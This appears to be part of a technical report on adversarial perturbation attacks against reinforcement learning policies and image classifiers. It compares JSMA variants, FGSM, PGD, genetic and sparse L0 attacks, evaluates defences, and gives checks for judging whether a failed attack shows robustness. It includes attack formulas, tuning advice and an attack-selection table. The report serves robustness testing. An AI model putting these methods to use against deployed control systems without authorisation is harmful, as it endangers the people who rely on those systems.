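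Trying several values of theta can add a lot of computation. With nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and a limit of 50 rounds for each, a failed search computes 450 Jacobians for a single decision, compared with 50 for a fixed theta. Doubling theta each time (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8) reduces this to 200. If the lowest theta is enough to change the decision, the search takes no more computation than using that theta alone.

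Lin and colleagues don't give the starting theta, the increment, the maximum or the limit on rounds. The limit matters a lot when steps are small. A round that moves two features by 0.1 adds at most 0.2 to the L1 cost, so reaching 8.33, the average for their most damaging attack, would take at least 42 rounds. With a theta of 0.9, five rounds could be enough. An attack with a fixed theta of 0.1 may therefore fail only because it runs out of rounds.

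An attacker can also calculate the step by dividing the gap between the two scores by the rate at which the margin rises. In the example, the steps are 0.20, 0.067 and 0.010, which bring both features to within 0.001 of the point where the action switches, with a total L1 perturbation of about 0.55. This method is a suggestion based on the formulas, and Lin and colleagues did not test it. It needs a maximum step because the calculated step becomes very large when the rate is close to zero.

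The JSMA implementation in the software library *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) takes the step size, theta, as an input, and the sign of theta sets the direction of the change. A tester can increase the step size by running such an implementation repeatedly with theta values of larger magnitude, but has to try both signs.

### Win rates with fixed and growing steps

Lin and colleagues played 100 games for each setting. Their "JSMA" and "d-JSMA" both score pairs of features, so the comparison tests the step size, not the grouping. The table's columns are three of the target rules described earlier: local worst (LW), optimized worst (OW) and optimized worst with regularization (OWR). Each figure is the share of games the team won.

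| theta | LW | OW | OWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed, 0.1 | 2% | 83% | 81% |
| fixed, 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| fixed, 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| growing | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A step of 0.1 is too small for OW and OWR, because a well-chosen target action does little harm if the attacker can rarely make the victim take it. At that step, the team won 83% of its games against OW, but it won only 3.4% when the attacker controlled the victim directly and made it act randomly.

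The table shows no sign of overshooting, since the win rate never rises as theta increases. Overshooting may still have spoiled individual decisions without affecting the result of a game. A fixed theta of 0.9 already reduced the win rate to zero, so any advantage of the growing step can only appear in the reward or the cost.

LW was the only rule that worked with a theta of 0.1. This is surprising if a large gap in Q-value makes a target hard to force, because LW targets the lowest-valued action, which always has the largest gap. That action may respond more strongly to some features, which would offset its larger gap. The rules may also lead the victim into different situations. A victim that has walked out of sight of the enemy has no attack actions available, and its target may be easier to force there. LW may also do more damage when it succeeds only some of the time, because each action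 it forces is a serious mistake on its own, whereas OW plans a whole sequence. A tester could separate these effects by running all three rules on the same stored observations.

### Lost reward against L1 cost

Lin and colleagues also report how much each attack reduced the team's reward and the average L1 size of the perturbation. Random actions under direct control reduced the reward by 8.90, and the third column shows how much larger each attack's reduction was. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

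| attack | reward lost | above 8.90 | L1 cost | reward lost per unit of L1 | amount above 8.90 per unit of L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWR, growing theta | 10.62 | 1.72 | 8.33 | 1.27 | 0.21 |
| OW, growing theta | 10.54 | 1.64 | 9.01 | 1.17 | 0.18 |
| OWR, theta 0.9 | 10.43 | 1.53 | 9.80 | 1.06 | 0.16 |
| OW, theta 0.9 | 10.42 | 1.52 | 9.62 | 1.08 | 0.16 |
| LW, theta 0.9 | 9.78 | 0.88 | 6.34 | 1.54 | 0.14 |

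LW has the lowest L1 cost and removes the most reward per unit of L1. If only the damage beyond that of random actions counts, LW drops from first to last and OWR with a growing theta comes first. This second ranking isn't a true measure of efficiency, because an attacker would also have to perturb the observations to force random actions, and Lin and colleagues do not report the L1 cost of doing so. It does show that random actions alone could account for most of the reward lost under LW.

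OWR with a growing theta reduces reward more than three of the other attacks, at a lower cost. LW at 0.9 is the only real alternative. Moving from LW to OWR adds 1.99 to the L1 cost and reduces reward by another 0.84. However, this changes both the target rule and the step size, and the published cost comparison does not include LW with a growing theta.

In the results for OW and OWR, where the effect of the step size can be isolated, a growing theta mainly lowers the attack's L1 cost. Compared with a fixed theta of 0.9, it lowers the L1 cost by 6% for OW and 15% for OWR. It increases the lost reward by only 0.12 and 0.19, respectively, when the team normally earns 20.

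OWR's regularization penalty favours targets with a small gap. It lowers the cost from 9.01 to 8.33 when theta grows, but not when theta is fixed at 0.9 (9.80 with the penalty, 9.62 without). This may be because each round at 0.9 can add as much as 1.8 to the cost, so a smaller gap lowers the cost only if it saves a whole round. With smaller steps, the attacker can stop soon after the victim switches.

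### Why the cheapest attack does less damage

The L1 cost measures how far the attacker moved the observation, not how much harm the resulting action did. With direct control of the victim's actions, the LW rule reduced reward by 9.48 and the OWR rule by 10.65. Even a perfect perturbation method can only make the victim follow the chosen rule, so the maximum reward loss is smaller with LW than with OWR.

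For the same reason, OWR with a growing theta left the team with less reward than LW with a fixed theta, even though OWR's target success rate was slightly lower. As an invented example, suppose LW forced its target action in 98 of 100 decisions and each forced action reduced the reward by 0.100, for a total loss of 9.8. If OWR succeeded in only 95 decisions but reduced the reward by 0.112 each time, the total loss would be 10.6. A failed search can also do harm, because the altered observation may lead the victim to choose an action that is neither its original choice nor the target.

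The averages also don't show how much the cost varies between decisions. Lin and colleagues plot the distribution of perturbation sizes for each attack, and the scale of one plot runs up to 70. OWR with a growing theta has the highest peak near zero, and above an L1 cost of 5 it has a lower density than OW with a growing theta. The growing-step attacks generally have a larger share of small perturbations than the fixed-step ones. An attacker with a strict limit on L1 cost should therefore look at the share of decisions below that limit, which can't be determined from an average of 8.33.

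Part of the peak near zero may come from decisions where OWR picked the victim's original action, so no attack was needed. Lin and colleagues don't say whether the averages include these decisions, or what cost they assign to a failed search. Either choice can change the average even if the attack stays the same.

### Range limits and discrete features

Large steps make it more important to keep each feature within its permitted range. Wiyatno and Xu clip each altered pixel to its valid range and, optionally, to a maximum distance from its original value. For the StarCraft features, the same rule would look like this, where x is the original value, x′ the altered one, ε the largest permitted change, and low and high the ends of that feature's range:

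clipped value = min(high, x + ε, max(low, x − ε, x′))

Once a feature can no longer move in one direction, an implementation should also stop selecting it for changes in that direction. Otherwise the attack may choose the same feature in every round without changing anything. The implementation must compute the L1 cost from the clipped observation, because multiplying the number of rounds by 2 × theta would overstate it.

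Some StarCraft features, such as distance and health, cannot be negative, so they cannot use the full range from −1 to 1. Features can also depend on one another. Samvelyan and colleagues give each agent both the distance to another unit and its relative x and y coordinates. If an enemy is 0.6 away directly to the east, lowering only the distance to 0.1 produces an observation that is impossible in the game and that a simple consistency check would detect.

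Many of the StarCraft agent's features are discrete. *SMAClite*, a 2023 paper on a lightweight version of the test bed, lists a flag for whether the agent can attack each enemy and a code for each unit's type, along with continuous features such as distance and health. If the entries for teammates have the same layout as those for enemies, 47 of the agent's 96 features are continuous and the other 49 are flags and codes, including the agent's last action and its identity. This count is a reconstruction, not a figure from Lin and colleagues.

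In the main experiments, Lin and colleagues treated every feature as continuous, so an attack could set a flag to 0.4 or encode an enemy as 90% Stalker and 100% Zealot. A valid change of type would lower one entry of the type code from 1 to 0 and raise another from 0 to 1, an L1 distance of 2. d-JSMA can't do this in one round because it moves both features of a pair in the same direction.

They also ran the attack on the continuous features alone and noticed no major difference in performance, though they give no figures. The attack therefore probably did not depend on impossible flags and codes. The check doesn't show whether the continuous readings stayed consistent with one another, or whether the attack had to make larger changes with only about half the features to choose from.

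### One team on one map

All of these results come from one victim on the map 2s3z, and Lin and colleagues give no confidence intervals. With 100 games per setting, the win rates of 83% and 81% are indistinguishable, and a setting with zero wins could have a true win rate of up to about 3%. The difference between 2% and 83% is far too large to be due to chance.

Differences in reward are harder to judge. LW reduced reward by 9.78 through perturbations but by only 9.48 under direct control, where the victim followed the rule at every step. The perturbations may have had an additional effect, such as disturbing the victim's memory. The difference of 0.30 may also be noise, in which case the gains of 0.12 and 0.19 from the growing step could easily be noise too. The reductions in L1 cost also have no reported spread.

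More games with the same team would narrow the intervals but would not show whether another team behaves the same way. Samvelyan and colleagues recommend repeating experiments over several independent training runs, and they report the median and the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile over five runs. Ellis, Cook and colleagues find that this test bed has too little randomness and hidden information to require complex policies that respond to observations. Repeated games may therefore be more alike than a reader would expect from a sample of 100.

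The right perturbation size may also differ between maps. *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks* (2023) trains teams on four StarCraft maps and sets the perturbation magnitude at 0.05 on 2s3z but 0.2 on the other three, so a theta tuned on 2s3z could be a poor choice on other maps.

Mohan and colleagues report results over a range of perturbation sizes instead of a single average loss of return. They cap the largest change at five values from 0 to 0.05, so their highest cap is half the smallest fixed step in the StarCraft study. For each cap they run 40 episodes with each of three random seeds. They then divide the area under the curve of return against cap by the area without an attack. For JSMA against a Q-network on LunarLander, this ratio is 0.920. If straight lines join the measured points, the return could fall steadily to 84% of normal at the largest cap,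 or it could stay normal up to a cap of 0.025 and then fall to 68% at the largest cap. Because the ratio is the same in both cases, a tester choosing a step size or a safe limit needs the curve itself.

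## Comparing saliency attacks with the alternatives

A saliency attack changes a few features by large amounts, while the most common alternatives change every feature by a small amount. Which kind does more damage depends heavily on how the size of the perturbation is measured, and the published comparisons do not all use the same measure.

### Attacks that change every feature

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every feature by the same amount ε, in the direction that raises a loss L:

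x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L)

For a policy, the loss L is usually −log p, where p is the probability of the policy's most probable action, so raising the loss makes that action less likely. If the loss were linear, no change with an L-infinity norm of ε would raise it more than the single step taken by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the derivatives after each one, keeping the total change to each feature within ε.

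In the earlier three-feature example, changing every feature needed the smallest cap, and changing only x1 needed the smallest total (L1) change.

Huang and colleagues found something similar on trained policies in their 2017 Atari study. When they ran FGSM with an ε of 0.001 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the return fell by half or more in many cases. They also ran an L1 version, which moves the pixels with the largest derivatives to the ends of their range until the total change reaches ε times the number of features. With 28,224 features and the same ε, that total is enough to move about 28 pixels across their whole range. This version reduced the return the most for a given ε. In one frame of Pong, it added a fake ball below the real one. Like JSMA, the L1 version ranks features by a derivative and changes the top ones, but it doesn't need to search over pairs.

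### A dense attack on the StarCraft agent

The StarCraft team still won 28.7% of its games against ordinary FGSM, which is untargeted. Lin and colleagues therefore built it-FGSM, a targeted, iterative version that follows the derivative of the target action's Q-value instead of that of the loss. It worked best with local worst targets, cutting the team's reward from 20 to 11.63 and its win rate to 7.33%. Directly controlling the victim to act at random did more damage. It-FGSM forced the target action less often with optimized worst targets.

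The perturbations from it-FGSM had an L1 norm of 20.37. With the same target rule and a theta of 0.9, JSMA removed 17% more reward with an L1 norm less than a third as large. However, a dense attack with an L1 norm of 20.37 could change each feature by only about 0.21, whereas one round of JSMA at that theta changes two features by up to 0.9. Lin and colleagues don't report L-infinity norms, and the ranking could reverse under a cap on the change to each feature.

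It-FGSM also has a weakness unrelated to density. It follows the derivative of the target's Q-value, which includes the common part that shifts all the actions' Q-values together. In the three-feature example, the target's derivatives are 2.3, −1.8 and 0.1, so it-FGSM raises x1, lowers x2 and raises x3. If each moves by 0.1, the Q-values of action 1 and the target both rise by 0.42, and the margin stays at −0.20. Following the derivative of the target's softmax probability would raise all three features and improve the margin to −0.16, and following the derivative of the margin would improve it to −0.14.

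This calculation is original to this report, and Lin and colleagues did not test whether the common part limited it-FGSM. But they saw strong alignment in this agent, so their comparison is weak evidence against dense attacks in general. It would be fairer to compare d-JSMA with PGD on the margin, using the same target actions.

### RoAd-RL's results on LunarLander and Highway

Mohan and colleagues compared FGSM, PGD and JSMA on six agents, training one with each of three methods (DQN, PPO and SAC) in each of two environments. DQN trains a Q-network, and PPO trains a policy that outputs action probabilities. SAC trains a policy with continuous actions, such as an exact engine thrust, so its results are only indirectly relevant to discrete-action policies. They tested each agent under every combination of four attack conditions (including no attack) and eight defence conditions (including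 no defence), for a total of 192 configurations with 600 episodes each.

The table gives the area under the return curve, relative to the area without an attack, for undefended agents and caps up to 0.05. A lower figure means a more damaging attack.

| agent | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
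| Highway, DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| Highway, PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |

JSMA did the least damage to the LunarLander DQN. By default, it changes the two most salient of the eight features in each iteration, under the same cap per feature as FGSM and PGD. This cap favours FGSM and PGD because they change all eight features. If all eight mattered equally, changing two would have a quarter of the effect of changing eight.

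JSMA nevertheless caused 39% of the loss that FGSM caused (0.080 against 0.207). If it changed the same two features throughout, its total change (L1) was a quarter of FGSM's. If later iterations changed other features, the total could have been as high as FGSM's. Mohan and colleagues do not report it. A tester could remove this uncertainty by giving both attacks the same L1 limit. At the largest cap, FGSM's total change is 0.4, so JSMA could change two features by 0.2 each.

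PGD's weaker result against this DQN is surprising because PGD repeats FGSM's calculation ten times. Mohan and colleagues suggest that one gradient step is already enough to cross sensitive decision boundaries. PGD's step size may also contribute. Each of its ten steps is a tenth of the cap, so a feature reaches the cap only if every step goes in the same direction. Eight steps up and two down leave it at 60% of the cap, whereas FGSM always uses the full amount. Both attacks also maximise a loss rather than the harm done, and the published ratios have no measure of spread.

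The paper calls JSMA the weakest attack on LunarLander, but in its own SAC results JSMA lowered the return by a fifth on average, while FGSM hardly lowered it. For continuous actions, the paper caps the L2 norm, which puts a sparse attack at less of a disadvantage than an L-infinity cap does. If eight features are equally useful, changing two achieves half the effect of changing all eight under an L2 cap, but a quarter under an L-infinity cap. The package page by Mohan and colleagues lists only the L-infinity norm for JSMA, so it is uncertain which limit applied to JSMA in the SAC runs.

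A tester can learn little about attacks from the PPO results. On LunarLander, PPO had learned poorly, and small perturbations sometimes improved its landings. On Highway, its ratio was 1.000 under every attack and defence in the published table, as it would be if the policy ignored its observation. Recording how often the action changed would show whether it did.

Neither the paper nor the package page specifies whether JSMA scores pairs of features jointly. The description "perturbs top-k features" better fits a ranking of single features, but a tester would have to read the package's attack code to confirm this and identify the scoring rule. The benchmark does not test d-JSMA's growing step size, and Mohan and colleagues leave multi-agent environments to future work.

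### Defences that hurt more than the attack

Each defence in the benchmark alters the observation after the attack and before the policy sees it. These are the ratios for the DQN on LunarLander:

| defence | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| average of the last 3 observations | 0.805 | 0.871 | 0.885 |
| median of the last 5 observations | 0.794 | 0.847 | 0.886 |
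| added Gaussian noise | 0.728 | 0.804 | 0.813 |
| rounding to 4 bits | 0.547 | 0.429 | 0.431 |
| clipping of outliers | −0.453 | −0.467 | −0.499 |
| detector | −2.018 | −2.019 | −2.027 |

Averaging helped slightly against FGSM and PGD, but it cannot remove a change that the attacker repeats at every step, since the average of three equal shifts is the same shift. Against JSMA, every defence in the table made the result worse, presumably because the attack did so little damage that the distortion from the defence outweighed any benefit.

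Rounding to 4 bits leaves 16 possible values, which are about 0.13 apart for a feature that runs from −1 to 1. Rounding can therefore move such a feature by up to 0.067, more than the largest attack could. The detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one it classified as clean. Its ratio was almost the same for all three attacks, which suggests that the detector itself caused nearly all the damage. Results for the defences without an attack would confirm this, but the published table does not include them.

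On Highway, the defended DQN stayed between 0.911 and 0.998. The attacks in this library receive the policy but not the defence, so these figures don't show how a defence would perform against an attacker who took it into account. Anyone repeating the experiment will find that version 0.0.2 of the package lists a defence based on principal components but no detector.

### Sparse attacks with full access

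The comparison between JSMA and other sparse attacks is much better documented for images. Combey and colleagues compared JSMA with their probability-weighted variants, WJSMA and TJSMA. Neither variant removes the alignment problem. On small colour test photographs, with a chosen target class, JSMA succeeded 84.9% of the time and changed 46.1 features on average. WJSMA succeeded 95.0% of the time with 38.8 features, and TJSMA 97.0% with 37.5. These averages cover only successful attempts, so TJSMA's average was the lowest even though it included difficult cases on which JSMA failed.

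JSMA's success rate on handwritten digits was 87.3% against one network and 96.7% against a slightly less accurate network with a similar design. This difference is about as large as the gain from WJSMA or TJSMA, so success rates from different papers are a poor basis for ranking attacks.

The Carlini–Wagner L0 attack first finds an adversarial input with a small L2 change, then repeatedly removes the features that contribute little to the result and searches again with those that remain. On 100 of the small photographs, it succeeded 99.9% of the time and changed 25.0 features on average. But it took about an hour and a half to produce nine targeted examples from one photograph, compared with 100 seconds for WJSMA or TJSMA.

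Combey and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 images of traffic signs, each with 3,072 features:

| attack | success | features changed | seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 91.4% | 20.7 | 3.6 |
| WJSMA | 95.3% | 17.6 | 0.8 |
| TJSMA | 96.9% | 15.9 | 0.7 |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.4% | 19.0 | 7.5 |
| Maximal WJSMA | 99.4% | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 97.8% | 13.6 | 261 |

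Maximal WJSMA succeeded slightly more often than the Carlini–Wagner attack and changed only two more features, in a fortieth of the time. Speed matters more for a policy than for a classifier because the attacker must find a new perturbation at every step. At 261 seconds per perturbation, the Carlini–Wagner attack would take 36 hours to attack an episode of 500 decisions, compared with about six minutes for TJSMA. It is therefore more practical on a small set of stored observations, where researchers can use it to measure how many unnecessary features a faster attack changed.

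The same paper compares untargeted TJSMA with FGSM. On the small photographs, the mean L1 distance was 150.9 for FGSM and 13.3 for TJSMA. FGSM changed each feature by at most 0.05, while TJSMA sets each selected feature to its maximum, which changes a dark pixel by almost 1. FGSM had the lower L2 distance on these photographs (2.74 against 2.93), although Combey and colleagues conclude that TJSMA is lower on both measures. FGSM succeeded on 88.2% of the photographs and TJSMA on all of them.

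### Changing a few pixels without derivatives

An attacker who can only query the policy cannot compute a saliency map. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a genetic algorithm to find a few pixels to change. The algorithm starts with ten candidate perturbations, each a list of pixel positions and values, and scores them by running the policy. The score is the probability of the most likely other action minus that of the original action, so a positive score means the action has changed. The algorithm keeps the best candidates, combines and mutates them, and repeats until a score turns positive or it has run the policy 400 times.

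Qu and colleagues attacked policies from four training methods on six Atari games, and changing four or fewer pixels made most of them fail almost completely. On Breakout, changing a single pixel cut the reward of all four policies by more than half. On Qbert, changing two pixels reduced a DQN's score from 10,000 to zero. They report lost reward and a query limit, not the share of searches that succeeded or the time taken, so their results can't go in the same table as those of Combey and colleagues. Their pixel count may also understate the L0 cost. The policy receives four stacked frames, and a perturbation is defined only by its position within a frame and its value, so one "pixel" could be as many as four input features.

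They also attack only the frames in which the policy is confident, judged by the entropy of its action probabilities. Entropy is 0 when one action is certain and, after scaling, 1 when all are equally likely. In Pong, it is low when the ball is near the paddle. Changing one pixel in an average of six frames out of 535 reduced a DQN's reward on Breakout from 224 to 13.7.

This way of choosing frames needs care with a Q-network because Qu and colleagues apply a softmax to the Q-values, which makes the entropy depend on their scale. The Pong values of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.0 from the first section give a scaled entropy of 0.93, so an attack with a threshold of 0.6 would skip that frame. Multiplying the Q-values by ten would not change the policy's choice, but it would lower the entropy to about 0.33, below the threshold.

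Successive frames are similar, so a perturbation that works on one often helps with the next. When Qu and colleagues added the previous frame's best perturbation to the starting candidates, the search was much faster and sometimes succeeded immediately. A saliency attack could likewise try its last successful perturbation before computing a new Jacobian.

The other option for an attacker without the weights is to compute the perturbation on a substitute policy. When Huang and colleagues did this in the Atari study, using a policy trained with a different algorithm from the target's, the L1 version of FGSM lost little of its effect in most cases.

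### Recent L0 attacks

Sparse attacks on image classifiers have moved well beyond JSMA. *σ-zero* (2024) replaces the L0 count with a smooth approximation that gradient descent can minimise. Changing a feature by x adds x²/(x² + σ) to the total. If σ is 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of a feature and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a related approximation to limit the number of changed features, pixels or groups of pixels. A version for policies could treat all the readings from one sensor as a group, which would match an attacker who controls that sensor.

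Researchers currently test networks against pixel-sparse attacks with sparse-AutoAttack, which combines three attacks and counts the network as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of sparse PGD, which takes gradient steps on both the choice of pixels and their values. The third, Sparse-RS, swaps pixels at random and keeps a swap only if it improves the attack's loss. Their success rates can differ widely. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports results for a network trained to resist sparse PGD, which classifies 67.0% of unaltered images correctly. When attacks may change ten pixels, its accuracy falls to 56.8% under the stronger version of sparse PGD and to 41.6% under Sparse-RS.

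The strongest single attack among these is GRS, from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026). It keeps the number of changed pixels fixed and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. It picks swaps at random, with probabilities that depend on the gradient, and uses the gradient's sign to set each new value to the highest or lowest possible. It then runs the network and keeps the swap only if the loss improved. Across 18 combinations of model and setting, GRS was significantly stronger than the ensemble sparse-AutoAttack on eight and more than one percentage point weaker on only one. It needed less than half of the ensemble's maximum computation.

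The paper also measured how well a gradient predicts the effect of a large change to a pixel. On nine models for small photographs, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in the margin was only 0.10 to 0.28. On two models for large photographs, the pixels predicted to help the attack most made it slightly worse on average. GRS's failure rate rose by 9 to 29 percentage points when it kept every swap instead of testing each one.

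JSMA and d-JSMA already run the network after each round, so they could also undo any round that lowered the margin and exclude that pair until another change succeeds. In the three-feature example, this would stop JSMA from raising x3. However, undoing these rounds would also block an attack that has to lower the margin briefly before raising it. The suggestion follows from the GRS results, but *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does not test JSMA or any policy.

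For short observations, a tester can run the policy on every candidate pair of inputs. On LunarLander, trying the highest and lowest permitted values for each pair takes only 112 runs and requires no derivatives, but it can miss attacks that need intermediate values.

### Which attack to use

The table lists which attacks suit the tester's level of access and the quantity the tester wants to minimize. The last column gives the source of the evidence, because several of the strongest sparse attacks come from work on image classifiers and may rank differently on policies.

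| observation | access | cost measure | attack | tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any size | weights | L-infinity | FGSM and PGD, using a softmax loss or the margin | policies for Atari, LunarLander and Highway (softmax loss on Atari) |
| about 10 features | queries | L0 | every pair at its extreme values | untested suggestion |
| about 100 features | weights | L0 or L1 | d-JSMA, alongside a ranking by the margin's derivative | d-JSMA on one StarCraft team; ranking untested |
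| thousands of pixels | weights | L1 | L1 version of FGSM | Atari policies |
| thousands of pixels | weights | L0, fixed limit | GRS | image classifiers |
| small images, few observations | weights | L0, as low as possible | Carlini–Wagner L0 | image classifiers |
| thousands of pixels | queries | L0 | genetic algorithm of Qu and colleagues | Atari policies |

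## Deciding whether a failed attack shows robustness

A failed saliency attack shows robustness only if no permitted change would make the policy take the target action. The attack can fail even when such a change exists, either because the sign test left no inputs to change or because the derivatives did not accurately predict the effect of larger changes.

Researchers have mistaken a failed attack for robustness before. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported that defensive distillation cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%, which they attributed to gradients shrinking by a factor of 10³⁰. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the inputs to the softmax and made two other minor changes to a standard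 attack. The modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of digit images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

Six checks help distinguish between the explanations. The first five should use the same observations, target actions and limits as the failed attack, so that a different result can't be due to an easier task.

### Count the candidates

The first check is to count the features and pairs that pass the sign test in each round, excluding features that can't move any further, and to record why the attack stopped.

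If no feature pair passes the saliency test in the first round, the attack never tested the policy, so its failure doesn't show robustness. If the candidates run out in a later round, the attack stopped partway. If plenty of candidates remain and the attack still fails, either something other than a lack of candidates caused the failure or the test is passing the wrong features. The log should also include the highest score, because a careless implementation may change the first pair on its list when every score is zero.

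This count would probably have exposed the problem with distillation, because the product of two such small derivatives rounds to zero.

In their paper on JSMA, Papernot and colleagues interpreted a low count differently, as a sign that the input is hard to attack. Their adversarial distance for an input X and a target t is

A(X, t) = 1 − (number of features with a positive score) / M

where M is the number of features and the scores come from the first round. A distance near 1 is supposed to mean a difficult target. They also proposed using the smallest distance over many inputs and targets as a measure of a whole network's robustness.

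"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" tests this idea by averaging the distance for each combination of original and target digit, counting pairs of pixels instead of single ones. The averages followed a pattern similar to that of a second measure, hardness, calculated from the success rates and numbers of changed pixels at nine different budgets. But both measures depend on JSMA, so the result suggests only that the distance predicts how hard an input is for JSMA. The same input may be easy for another attack.

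Gradient alignment can cause this. In the earlier comparison of three policies whose only changeable feature was x1, the adversarial distance was 1 for all three, although one policy needed a change ten times as large as the other two did.

Removing the common part doesn't fix the measure. Nearly every feature then passes on one of the two maps, so counting both maps gives a distance near 0 for both robust and fragile policies. The count also ignores the size of the derivatives. If every derivative became 100 times smaller while the gaps between scores stayed the same, the attacker would need changes about 100 times larger, but the measured distance would be the same.

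### Repeat the attack with a margin score

The second check replaces the saliency score with the derivative of the margin and allows each feature to increase or decrease. If this attack succeeds, the policy was not robust, and the original attack failed because of its scoring rule.

If it fails too, the tester can compare the predicted change in the margin with the actual change after each round. The two-action policy in the discussion of step size had a margin of −0.2 + s − s², where s is the change to each of two features. Based on the derivative at the start, a step of 0.05 should raise the margin by 0.05. It actually raises the margin by 0.0475, or 95% of the prediction. A step of 0.9 from the same point raises it by only 10% of the predicted amount.

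The policy is more likely to be robust if the predictions stay accurate and the features reach their limits before the gap closes. If the predictions are poor, the tester should try smaller steps before drawing any conclusion.

A single failed rerun can also mislead, because implementations differ. For example, Wiyatno and Xu's logit-based attacks succeeded on distilled networks, contradicting an earlier study.

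### Search small inputs directly

The third check tries every change to one or two features, without using derivatives. With 96 features and 20 alternative values for each, there are 1,920 ways to change one feature. There are 4,560 pairs of features with 20 × 20 values each, or about 1.8 million ways to change two. Stored as 32-bit numbers, these altered observations take up about 0.7 gigabytes, so a tester can run them through a small network in batches. Changing three features would need 1.1 billion runs for each decision, which is too many for routine use. On LunarLander, even changing four features takes only 11.2 million runs.

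If the search finds a working change within the limits where the margin attack found none, the derivatives (or the greedy order of the changes) misdirected that attack. If the search finds none either, the policy resists every tested change to one or two features at that observation. This is much stronger evidence of robustness than a failed saliency attack. However, twenty evenly spaced values from −1 to 1 are about 0.105 apart, so the search can miss a target action that ranks first only within a narrower interval. The policy may also still be vulnerable to changes in three or more features.

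### Attack without gradients

For larger groups of features, the tester has to sample changes instead of listing them all, so the fourth check is an attack such as the random search or the genetic algorithm in the previous section. Lin and colleagues also suggest finite differences, which estimate a slope by changing a feature and measuring the effect. Very small changes reproduce the local slopes that the gradient attack already uses, so the tester should include changes as large as those the attack makes. If an attack in this check succeeds, the policy is vulnerable and the gradient attack missed the vulnerability.

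*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of unreliable gradients. The researchers trained image classifiers, not policies for games or control. They used two small convolutional networks and the larger ResNet-18, trained on three collections of photographs. In the reinforcement learning version, the network guessed a label and received a reward of 1 if it was right. Each image was a complete one-step task, so no action affected a later observation.

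The table shows the share of small colour photographs (from the CIFAR-10 collection) that the six-layer network still classified correctly under attack.

| attack | supervised training | reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 limit of 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| PGD, L2 limit of 3.5 | 14.26% | 65.52% |
| PGD, L-infinity limit of 16/255 | 0.29% | 4.18% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 11.6% | 11.96% |
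| changes computed on the supervised network, L2 limit of 7.0 | 5.81% | 8.29% |

The last row shows that, under the same L2 limit, changes computed on the supervised network fooled the reinforcement learning network far more often than changes computed on the reinforcement learning network itself. This contradicts the impression from the first row that reinforcement learning is a strong defence.

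The third row makes the case even more clearly. Each photograph has 3,072 values, so moving every value by at most 16/255 produces an L2 change of at most 3.48. Such changes left only 4.18% of photographs correctly classified. All of them fit within the L2 limit of 3.5, yet the L2 attack left 65.52% correct, so it missed working changes on at least 61% of the photographs. (This follows from the published figures, but Zou and colleagues do not make the calculation.)

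The same comparison between norms works for policies and takes no extra work. If a dense attack with a cap of 0.05 changes the StarCraft agent's action, the total (L1) change is at most 96 × 0.05, or 4.8. The policy is therefore not robust to L1 changes of up to 4.8 at that observation, even if every saliency attack failed.

Zou and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between gradients at consecutive attack steps, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. It was about 0.8 for the supervised network and fell to about −0.2 for the other network. A tester can measure the same similarity for a policy's margin derivatives. Low or negative values mean that successive steps partly undo one another.

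I would not apply the 55.77% figure to any policy. Q-networks learn to estimate future reward, which is quite different from predicting labels, and even a softmax policy usually learns from rewards that arrive over many steps. The study also trained the reinforcement learning networks for 2,000 passes through the data and the supervised ones for 100, so training length may explain some of the difference.

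### Compare with random changes of the same size

For the fifth check, the tester takes the sizes of the changes in the failed attack and applies them to randomly chosen features, with random signs. If a change would push a feature outside its allowed range, the tester draws another feature. The new perturbation has the same L0, L1 and L-infinity norms as the original.

The saliency attack should be compared with the average over many random draws. The best of 1,000 draws is a small gradient-free attack, so one success among them is a reason to doubt robustness but not a fair measure of random change. If the saliency attack changes the action no more often than the average draw, its ranking adds nothing, and its failure is little evidence about what a better attack could do. If it does clearly worse, the ranking is selecting unhelpful features. If it does better but still fails on most observations,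 the ranking carries some information, and the results of the earlier checks matter more.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) used a similar control on Q-networks for six Atari games. It measured the drop in score as a fraction of the drop caused by always taking the worst action. Random noise caused drops of 0.027 to 0.078. In RoadRunner, a Carlini–Wagner perturbation of the same L2 size caused a drop of 0.876. In JamesBond, the attack and the noise each caused a drop of 0.038. A control for a sparse attack must match the number of changed pixels as well as the L2 size, and this noise matched only the L2 size because it was spread over the whole image.

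### Measure return as well as changed actions

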